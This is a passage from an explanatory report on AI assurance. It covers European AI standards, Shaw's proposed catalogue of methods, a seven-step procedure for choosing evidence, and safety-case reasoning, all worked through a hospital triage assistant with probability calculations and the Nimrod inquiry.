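| Transparency | prEN 18229-2 | Draft, with a German edition dated January 2027 |
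| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | Draft in July 2026 |
| Accuracy | prEN 18229-4 | In preparation |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Draft, out for comment in May 2026 |

The quality management standard EN 18286 covers how a company governs, documents and controls its AI work, so complying with it, as with ISO/IEC 42001, is weak evidence about any one product. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) calls it the first standard in support of the EU AI Act, and Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* gives October as the month it takes legal effect.

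It is hard to tell from the titles which draft standards cover robustness. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from the Luxembourg government, lists the main European documents, and none has robustness in its title. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a German catalogue entry, titles part 2 "Accuracy and robustness", but its summary describes a standard on transparency. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists accuracy separately, as part 4, so a reader who orders by title could buy the wrong document. The Luxembourg list also has no European standard devoted to interpretability, though it includes a 2025 international technical specification on the subject.

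Separate documents make it easier to give each subject a suitable method, but somebody has to fit them together. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) describes a planned technical report that will explain how the standards relate to one another. That report was also still in preparation in July 2026.

### Shaw's records and catalogue

None of these schemes lets an assessor compare methods by cost and strength. Shaw, a software engineering researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, proposed a way to do this in a keynote speech in July 2026. It starts with a record of what people know about each property of a system. Every entry has four parts: the attribute, its value, the credibility of that value, and its provenance, meaning where it came from. Shaw uses "attribute" for any property of interest, such as the delay before a program responds.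 For the assistant's serious error rate, the record might look like this:

| Attribute | Value | Credibility | Provenance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious error rate | Below 1 in 200 | 95% confidence required | The hospital's contract |
| Serious error rate | 1 in 400 | Low | The developer's test on its own training records |
| Serious error rate | No errors in 600 urgent adults | High | The assessor's test of version 3 |
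| Serious error rate | Probably higher at night | Medium | A senior nurse's judgement |

An ordinary specification would contain only the contract's figure. Shaw's record lists the requirement separately from the findings and holds several estimates, which may disagree. The nurse's entry suggests a gap in the assessor's testing, which may have covered mostly daytime patients. Each entry's source also shows what to revise after a change. When version 4 arrives, the assessor's result has to be checked again, but the contract's figure stays the same.

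Shaw also wants a "field guide" to assurance methods, a catalogue that describes them all in the same terms. It might have eight fields. Here are two invented entries for the hospital:

| Field | Reading the recovery plan | Disconnecting the record system ten times |
|---|---|---|
| Property | Recovery | Recovery |
| Information needed | The written plan | A working installation and agreed time limits |
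| Skill | Knowledge of how the department runs | An engineer and a senior nurse |
| Cost | One day | Six days |
| Scalability | Easy to repeat at other hospitals | Takes staff time at every hospital |
| Coverage | Every fault the plan mentions | One fault |
| Confidence | Low | High |
| Stage | Before or after installation | After installation |

With such a catalogue, a buyer could ask how much confidence their budget allows, or what it would cost to reach the level they require. The buyer would then look for the cheapest set of methods that is good enough. Shaw expects that buyers will usually settle for a sufficient set, since finding the best one may not be worth the effort.

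The catalogue does not yet exist, and Shaw presents both creating it and finding a mechanism for choosing from it as open problems. DSIT's portfolio is a partial substitute, because readers can search its case studies by technique and sector. But the case studies show what companies have tried, and DSIT does not endorse the methods. An assessor also needs to know how well each method works.

The confidence field will be the hardest to fill in because it depends on how often a method passes a system that should fail, which few researchers have measured. The auditing games described under interpretability are an exception, and in them the rate varied with the model and with the investigator using the tool. A single grade such as "high" would hide that variation, so a good catalogue would also list who used the method, on which systems, and how many known faults they missed.

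### A procedure for choosing

Until somebody builds the catalogue, an assessor can make the choice by hand in seven steps:

1. State the claim, with its conditions and limits.
2. Name what it is about: the model, the system or the organisation.
3. Identify its kind. It may concern an average, the worst case, recovery, inner working, disclosure or a relation between people.
4. List the methods that could produce evidence for that kind of claim.
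5. Drop the methods that would probably pass even if the claim were false.
6. Choose the cheapest set of the remaining methods that gives enough confidence.
7. Set an expiry date, and list the changes that would end the finding sooner.

Without the third step, an assessor might test the wrong claim. "The assistant resists manipulation" could mean that patients who exaggerate seldom move up the list, which is a claim about an average, or that a skilled tester can't find any wording that manipulates it, which is a claim about the worst case.

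The hospital's claim about the lost connection is a recovery claim about the system, including its nurses. The assessor lists three methods: reading the plan, studying the logs of past outages, and disconnecting the record system.

For the fifth step, suppose the medical director is 80% sure that the claim is true, and that a true claim passes any of these checks 95% of the time. It can fail occasionally because, for example, an engineer sets up the test wrongly. If the claim is false, the written plan may still look fine, say 60% of the time. The director's belief after a pass is then:

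(0.8 × 0.95) / (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.60) = 0.76 / 0.88 ≈ 86%

If a false claim passes the disconnection test only 10% of the time, the 0.60 becomes 0.10. A pass then leaves a chance of under 3% that the claim is false, compared with 14% after only reading the plan.

The 10% depends on how often the system fails to recover. A system that fails one time in five would still recover from ten disconnections in a row about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). One that fails one time in twenty would do so 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), so the six-day test is no better than reading the plan at detecting this rarer fault. An assessor therefore can't decide which methods to drop until the claim includes a maximum failure rate for recovery.

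A method too weak to support a claim can still help reject it early. If the plan turns out to be bad, the director's belief falls from 80% to 33%, and the hospital can demand repairs before spending six days on disconnections.

For the sixth step, suppose the director wants to be 95% sure. Studying the outage logs takes two days, and a false claim passes 30% of the time, so a pass raises belief to 93%. Adding the one-day review of the plan would raise it to just over 95%, in half the time the disconnections take. But this assumes that the two checks miss different faults. If the manager who wrote the plan also kept the logs, and left out the worst outages, a false claim that passed the log check might also pass the review. Belief would then stay near 93%, and the hospital would need the disconnections.

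The rates at which false claims pass are guesses here, but an assessor can measure some of them. For example, the assessor could deliberately break 20 copies of the assistant, each in a different way, and run the method on all of them. If the method passes two, the estimated rate is 10%. With so few copies, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 32%, so the director's confidence in the claim after a pass would be between 92% and more than 99%. Deliberate faults may also be easier to find than natural ones, which researchers suspect is true of the flaws planted in auditing games.

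Findings about different attributes expire for different reasons. A finding about recovery may lapse when the hospital replaces its record system or many of its nurses leave. A finding about disclosure needs renewal with every new version, and a finding about accountability needs it when somebody changes jobs. A security finding can go out of date even if the hospital changes nothing, because attackers may learn a new technique, so it needs a fixed expiry date as well as a list of changes that would require a new check.

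### The six claims for the hospital assistant

Applying the fifth step to the six claims rules out several popular kinds of evidence, such as management-system certificates for safety, satisfaction surveys for interpretability and completed disclosure forms for transparency.

| Attribute and kind | Claim, in short | Main method | Supporting method | Access needed | What stays unproved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
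| Safety: average | Fewer than 1 in 200 urgent adults end up in level 4 or 5 | Run the assistant on at least 600 urgent adults and compare its levels with two senior doctors' judgement | Hazard analysis | The finished product and past patient records | That rates are low in every small group of patients, or that nobody overlooked a hazard |
| Security: worst case | In five days, a skilled tester who can write only in the notes finds no wording that shifts a patient by two levels without changing the facts | Red teaming that adapts to the defences | An automated search for wording that works | The product and a description of its defences | Resistance to attackers with more time or another way in |
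| Resilience: recovery | After a lost link, nurses get a warning within a minute, and full ranking resumes within 30 minutes of its return with no patient missing | Repeated disconnections | A drill in which nurses rank patients on paper | The installed system and its staff | Recovery from faults that look different, especially silent ones |
| Interpretability: inner working | The displayed reason is the reading that matters most in at least 95 of 100 cases | Replace readings one at a time for a random sample of patients | The same explanations from a model with random weights | Scores for altered inputs, and the weights for the supporting check | Whether the reasons help nurses decide when to overrule |
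| Transparency: disclosure | The documentation is complete and matches the developer's records | Compare samples in both directions | Ask hospital managers to find specific answers | Internal test results, data records and change logs | Anything the developer never recorded |
| Accountability: relation | Someone with authority answers for every ranking, and complaints get a real answer within 30 days | Trace rankings and complaints from start to finish | Private interviews with staff | The hospital's records and people | Whether the arrangement would hold in a scandal |

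Each claim has a different main method, but the assessors can use some of the work for more than one claim. The patients for the interpretability test can come from the 600 in the safety test, and when the engineer disconnects the record system, they can also check whether the log of rankings survives.

The check on the developer's records should come early, because several other findings depend on those records. The drill takes nurses away from patients, so it can wait until the assistant has passed the less disruptive tests.

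The hospital can use the last column to decide what to spend money on next. If the director worries most about attackers with more time, the hospital can pay for 20 days of red teaming instead of five. The hospital could find out whether the reasons help nurses by running the trial of two groups of nurses described under interpretability, but more red teaming would not show this.

### Judgement and disputed definitions

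A sceptic could say that all this only looks objective. Somebody has to guess the 80%, choose the kind of claim and decide that 95% is enough, and people disagree about how to define the attributes. CDEI, for instance, doubts that any single concept of fairness will be accepted everywhere.

Disputed definitions cause limited problems here because the assessor tests a claim, and people can agree on whether a claim is true while disagreeing about what to call it. For example, one director may call an assistant interpretable if its displayed reasons are true, while another may do so only if nurses know when to overrule it. The assessor can test each claim with a different method, and both directors can use both results as long as the report makes clear which claim each result supports.

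Better methods also reduce the influence of the starting guess. Suppose a second director begins 50% sure that the hospital's recovery claim is true, 30 percentage points below the first. After a pass on the written plan, the second director is 61% sure and the first is 86% sure, a gap of 25 points. After a pass on the disconnections, they are 90% and 97% sure, a gap of about seven points.

When assessors apply a published standard instead of their own judgement, much of the judgement moves to the committee that wrote the standard. The European cybersecurity draft provides "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure adequately achieves a security goal, according to DIN's catalogue entry, *Artificial intelligence* (2026). But people still had to choose the criteria, and someone has to set the goal. Outsiders may find it hard to see how they made these choices. Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho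 raised this problem with the European Commission on 27 November 2026, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

Whatever methods are used, people should decide the questions that tests cannot settle, such as how many missed heart attacks a hospital may accept in return for shorter queues, or whether software should rank patients at all. An impact assessment can include patients and staff in that discussion, and the assessor can then test the system against limits based on its conclusion.

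For the rest, the assessor should write down each choice before seeing any results, along with the methods considered and rejected, as NIST advises. Two assessors who reach different conclusions can then find the step where they diverged. If one thinks a false claim would pass the outage-log check 30% of the time and the other thinks 70%, they can have someone who doesn't know the outcomes run the check on logs from hospitals where recovery is known to have failed, and count how many pass.

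## How separate findings are joined into one judgement

Once the specialists have finished, the hospital's medical director must decide from six findings whether to switch the assistant on. Engineers in aviation, rail and nuclear power have long faced the same problem. They usually solve it with an assurance case, a written argument that links a top claim, through smaller claims, to evidence. If the top claim is about safety, they call the argument a safety case. AI developers have begun to write such arguments too, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 2026 is one example.

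### Building a small case

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes three basic parts of a safety case. A claim is a true-or-false statement about a particular thing. Evidence, such as a test result, establishes facts that people can trust. An argument explains why the evidence, or a group of smaller claims, supports a larger claim. Many safety cases also record defeaters, which are reasons to doubt some part of the case.

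Suppose the hospital's top claim is that the assistant will put fewer than 1 in 200 urgent adults in level 4 or 5 over the next year. The assessor starts with the safety test, in which version 3 made no serious errors with 600 urgent adults.

The assessor then asks how the top claim could be false even if the test result is correct. For example, an attacker could break into the hospital's server after the test and install a model that puts heart attacks in level 5. The 600 clean results would then describe software that the hospital no longer runs. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) quotes a British government slogan about this kind of risk, "if it's not secure it's not safe". The hospital's safety claim therefore depends on the security claim that the software ranking the patients is the software the assessor tested.

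The patients could also change, so the case needs a third claim.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Recorded doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Version 3 makes serious errors with fewer than 1 in 200 urgent adults like those in the test. | No serious errors with 600 urgent adults | Most of the 600 arrived during the day. |
| The software that ranks patients is the version 3 that the assessor tested. | A weekly check of the software's fingerprint, and an attempted break-in that failed | The fingerprint covers the model but not the thresholds between levels. |
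| Next year's patients will resemble those in the test. | A monthly comparison of ages and readings | A new illness might leave the usual readings normal. |

Next, the assessor deals with the doubts. Including more patients who arrived at night in the test would answer the first, and extending the fingerprint to cover the thresholds would remove the second. The third remains because nobody can rule out a new illness, so the director has to decide whether to accept that doubt, perhaps on condition that senior doctors review a sample of cases every month.

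### Assurance 2.0

In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) propose a stricter version of the method. In many assurance cases, the smaller claims only suggest that the larger one is true. Bloomfield and Rushby want them to guarantee it wherever possible, so the writer has to state any missing condition as a separate claim, called a side-claim. For the hospital, the side-claim is that the three claims in the table cover every way the top claim could fail. Writing this down reveals a gap, because somebody might lower a patient's level through the wording of the notes, without touching the software. The assessor therefore adds a fourth claim, supported by the red team's finding.

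The goal is what philosophers call an indefeasible conclusion, which means the assessors have searched for doubts so thoroughly that they expect no credible new information to change the decision. Some doubts may remain if somebody has examined and accepted them.

Evidence also has to meet a stricter test. It has to be much likelier if the claim is true than if it is false, as in the earlier comparison of excellent records with a clean safety test. One of the measures that Bloomfield and Rushby discuss is:

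weight = (P(evidence if true) − P(evidence if false)) / (P(evidence if true) + P(evidence if false))

With the percentages from that comparison, excellent records have a weight of 0.09 as evidence of safety, while the clean test has 0.89. Bloomfield and Rushby usually prefer rough grades such as "low" and "high" to numbers, because the main benefit comes from considering how the claim could be false.

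This standard is hard to meet for AI. Bloomfield and Rushby write in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (2024) that justified confidence requires a nearly complete understanding of how a system works, which nobody has for a large neural network. Lee and colleagues add that developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it, and that a supplier may update the model without telling the company that built a product on it. There may also be no agreed right answer to test against.

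For that last problem, Lee and colleagues suggest comparative arguments, which are meant to show that a system is no worse than what it replaces. If the two senior doctors often disagreed about where patients belonged, the hospital could compare the assistant's results with those of nurses working without it. The comparison would support a weaker conclusion, because the nurses might also miss too many heart attacks.

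### How doubt adds up

Suppose the director is 95% confident in each of the six claims about the assistant. If the claims are independent, the chance that all six are true is 0.95⁶, or about 74%.

The claims may not be independent, but the director can still calculate a minimum for the chance that all six are true. Each claim has a 5% chance of being false. In the worst case, no two claims are ever false together, so the chance that at least one is false is 30%, and the chance that all six are true is 70%. In the best case, a single problem, such as falsified records, would make all six false at once, and the chance that all six are true is 95%.

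To be 95% confident in all six together, the director needs just over 99% confidence in each. If the director treats statistical confidence as a degree of belief, which is a simplification, the safety test alone would need to cover about 950 urgent adults instead of 600, without a serious error.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* when they applied Assurance 2.0 to a small part of a case about cyberattacks. That part claimed that a developer would detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take its model offline within seven days. It had seven components, and each needed about 99.3% confidence for the claim to reach 95%. Barrett and colleagues expect that level to be extremely hard to achieve, and the complete case would require an even higher one.

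These calculations also penalise thorough work, because every extra claim adds some doubt. A careful case with 40 claims can look worse than a careless one with five. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) therefore no longer recommend either calculation for general use. Instead, they choose a formula based on how the smaller claims support the larger one.

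| How the claims support the larger one | Calculation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| All must be true, and nobody knows how they are related | 1 minus the sum of the doubts | Six claims at 95% give at least 70%. |
| Each depends on the one before | Multiply the confidence in each, assuming the earlier ones are true | 97% that the software is unaltered and 95% that the unaltered software is safe enough give 92%. |
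| Different methods check the same claim | 1 minus the product of the doubts | Two methods at 95% and 90% give 99.5%. |
| Each covers a separate share of the risk | Weighted average | 90%, 95% and 80% for 60%, 30% and 10% of the risk give 90.5%. |

The second formula fits a safety claim that depends on security. Suppose the hospital learns that someone has broken into its server, and its confidence that the software is unaltered falls from 97% to 40%. Its confidence that the running assistant is safe then falls from 92% to 38%, although nobody has found anything wrong with the safety test. This calculation ignores the chance that an altered model is also safe. A new fingerprint check could restore most of the lost confidence in minutes.

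The third formula is reliable only if the two methods miss different faults. Bloomfield and Rushby multiply the result by their confidence that they do. If that confidence is 90%, the 99.5% becomes 89.5%, which is lower than the 95% from the better method alone. This seems too low, because a second check that finds nothing wrong shouldn't make the claim less believable. If the director instead uses 95% for the case where both methods miss the same faults, the result is about 99%.

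The weighted average estimates how much of the risk the case has dealt with, not the chance that all the claims are true. For the three claims in that example, this chance is only 68% if they are independent.

These formulas all need starting probabilities, which are mostly matters of judgement. Barrett and colleagues tried using language models as a panel of experts to estimate them. Outsiders can repeat that procedure, but its estimates can still be wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that careless use of numbers can suppress judgement. Before the space shuttle Challenger was lost in 1986, engineers had serious concerns about its seals in cold weather, but managers relied on risk figures that were too low. The numbers are most useful for finding the weakest part of a case and deciding what to check next.

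### Rules for an overall rating

Buyers often want a single grade. Suppose an assessor scores the assistant from 1 to 4 on each attribute and gives it 1 for security and 4 for everything else. The average is 3.5, which looks excellent, although an attacker could take control of the waiting list. Even if security counted for half of the total, the assistant would score 2.5.

Another option is to reduce every result to pass or fail. *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)* (Lupo, Vo and Locke, 2026) does this with evidence from different tools, then combines the results for claims into results for systems and organisations. Software can repeat the process continuously, which suits AI agents that change faster than auditors can review them. But a pass doesn't show the margin. Assistants with serious error rates of 1 in 201 and 1 in 2,000 would both pass the hospital's limit.

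A third option is to base the overall judgement on the lowest score. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule in a framework for outside assessors. The assessor first identifies the people in six roles, from the organisation's leaders to the communities the system affects. A chart of responsibilities shows which stages of the system's life to ask each person about. The assessor interviews them with a prepared set of questions and collects data, code, models and documents. A scoring guide describes four levels of practice for each topic, from "lagging" to "industry-leading", with separate scores for process and outcome.

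The assessor converts these scores into one of four ratings for each group of stages, such as testing and validation:

1. The assessor did not have enough access.
2. The system falls short of basic industry expectations.
3. The system meets basic expectations, but the evidence does not show best practice.
4. The system meets best practice.

The lowest stage rating becomes the overall rating. A single "lagging" score limits the rating of its stage, and therefore of the whole system, to 2.

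This rule prevents good work in one stage from hiding bad work in another, but it is sensitive to assessor mistakes. The report template has 41 topics, or 82 scores. If an assessor wrongly gave "lagging" 1% of the time, independently for each score, a sound system would have a 56% chance of receiving at least one wrong "lagging" score. The rating also doesn't show whether a system has one weakness or 30.

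Because inadequate access is the lowest rating, it can also conceal a known failure. A developer rated 2 for testing could refuse access to its training data, which would lower its overall rating to 1, "inadequate access". The report lists the rating for every stage, so readers should check those too. The ratings cover stages rather than attributes, so a hospital would still need separate findings on security or interpretability.

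Kim and colleagues tried the framework on two real systems. One was a tool for tagging business documents, which a private firm had already withdrawn. The researchers learned from interviews with four employees that the firm's leaders had pushed for an AI project despite little evidence that it would work. A designer called it something "no one was asking for". The other system helps a public agency allocate housing assistance and was still in testing. The researchers interviewed seven people, including a user who wanted to know how the model affected people but had no way to find out.

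Six experts also reviewed the framework. They generally found it sound and easy to learn, but one could not imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to outside assurance, and another thought it less suitable for general-purpose AI.

The pilots suggest that interviews can uncover serious problems, especially in the decision to build a system at all. They provide little evidence about the ratings, because the researchers did not collect outcome data such as the models' recorded performance. The researchers also ran the pilots themselves and revised the framework during them. Nobody has yet tested whether systems with higher ratings do less harm.

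Sometimes an assessor should give no overall rating. If nobody has checked one of the claims, or if the findings concern different versions of the software, a single grade would imply knowledge that the assessor doesn't have. A rating is also misleading when it depends mainly on how much weight each attribute gets and readers disagree about the weights, as a security officer and a patient with a complaint reasonably might.

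The director still has to decide, but can do so without a rating by setting a minimum for each claim. For instance, if the assistant fails only on interpretability, the hospital could switch it on but hide its stated reasons until the developer corrects them.

### When attributes conflict

Improving one attribute can make another worse. Suppose the red team finds a phrase that moves patients up the list. Publishing the phrase would make the assessment more transparent, but it would show patients how to jump the queue. Detailed logs let an investigator trace each decision, but they contain medical records that a thief could steal or an employee could read without permission.

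A fallback that keeps a service running can make it less safe. For example, the assistant still ranks patients provisionally when it can't look up their medicines. A patient who has hit their head while taking blood thinners may be bleeding inside the skull yet look well, so the assistant could miss the danger without the list of medicines. Suppose a test shows that the assistant misplaces 1 in 80 urgent adults when the lookup is down. That exceeds the limit of 1 in 200, so the nurses should take over, even though everyone will wait longer.

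An assurance case can't remove these conflicts, but it can record how the hospital resolved them.

| Conflict | Choice | Doubt that remains | When to reconsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency and security | Publish the red team's method and success rate now, and the phrase after the developer has fixed the flaw. | Outsiders can't yet check the finding. | When the fix is in place, or after 90 days |
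| Accountability and privacy | Keep full logs for two years, replace names with codes, and record who opens a log. | Staff could still recognise a patient with a rare illness. | After any improper access |
| Resilience and safety | Switch to ranking by hand when the medicines lookup fails. | Queues may grow faster than the nurses can sort them. | When the assistant meets the limit without the lookup |

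Each entry should also record who approved the choice, which alternatives they rejected and why. The people the choice could harm should have a say in it, because it's easy for a developer to accept a risk to other people, such as a risk to patients' privacy.

Small risks can add up, so somebody has to review the accepted ones together as well as one at a time. Bloomfield and Rushby call a remaining risk minor if it is acceptable on its own but might not be if there were many like it. For example, withholding one technical detail for security reasons may hardly matter to the hospital, but withholding 100 could leave it unable to check anything.

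Kim and colleagues' framework leaves such choices largely to judgement. For its top grade on openness, an organisation need only publish its methods, data and code "to the extent to which it is appropriate". The wording sensibly allows for security and privacy, but a secretive developer could use it as an excuse to withhold material unless the assessor demands reasons.

### The Nimrod inquiry and the risk of arguing backwards

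The main criticism of assurance cases is that they encourage people to start from the conclusion they want and look for evidence to support it. The standard example is the Nimrod, a British surveillance aircraft. In September 2006 one caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, reported in 2009 that the safety case had missed the aircraft's key dangers. The people responsible had widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for over 30 years, and this assumption undermined their work. Haddon-Cave recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases".

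AI developers face a similar temptation when they have already announced a launch date. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby call complacency and confirmation bias (the tendency to read evidence as support for what one already believes) the main hazards in assurance.

Barrett and colleagues recommend "safety-case red-teamers" from outside the developer, whose explicit goal is to find flaws in the argument. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that a separate team could write a counter-case, which argues that the top claim is false. This is easier than defending the claim, because the team needs to find only one serious flaw.

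Outside challenge is not enough by itself. The Nimrod's safety case had an independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, but Haddon-Cave found that it had failed in that role. The hospital could test its own challengers by inserting five errors into a copy of the case and counting how many they find.

Another reply is to keep a record of every doubt, including those the developer has answered, so that later readers can judge the answers. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a measure based on such a record, the number of doubts resolved out of the number raised. A score of 18 out of 20 means that two doubts are still open. But the measure counts all doubts equally, so a writer could improve the score by raising and resolving trivial ones. Barrett and colleagues would prioritise doubts by how much they threaten the top claim, how likely they are to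 be justified and how much work it would take to settle them.

The third reply is to update the case after every incident. If the assistant puts a patient with a heart attack in level 5, the assessor looks for the claim that turned out to be false and follows the links upward to see what else depended on it. If the cause was an altered threshold, the 600 test results are still valid for the original settings, but if the senior doctors misjudged the test cases, the safety test needs repeating.

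Lee and colleagues propose software to support this work. Its builder would add new test and monitoring results to the case, its validator would help government bodies or accredited outsiders check the case, and its registry would store the approved versions. An investigator could then compare the versions from before and after an incident to see whether the hospital had known about the doubt that proved justified, and who had accepted it.
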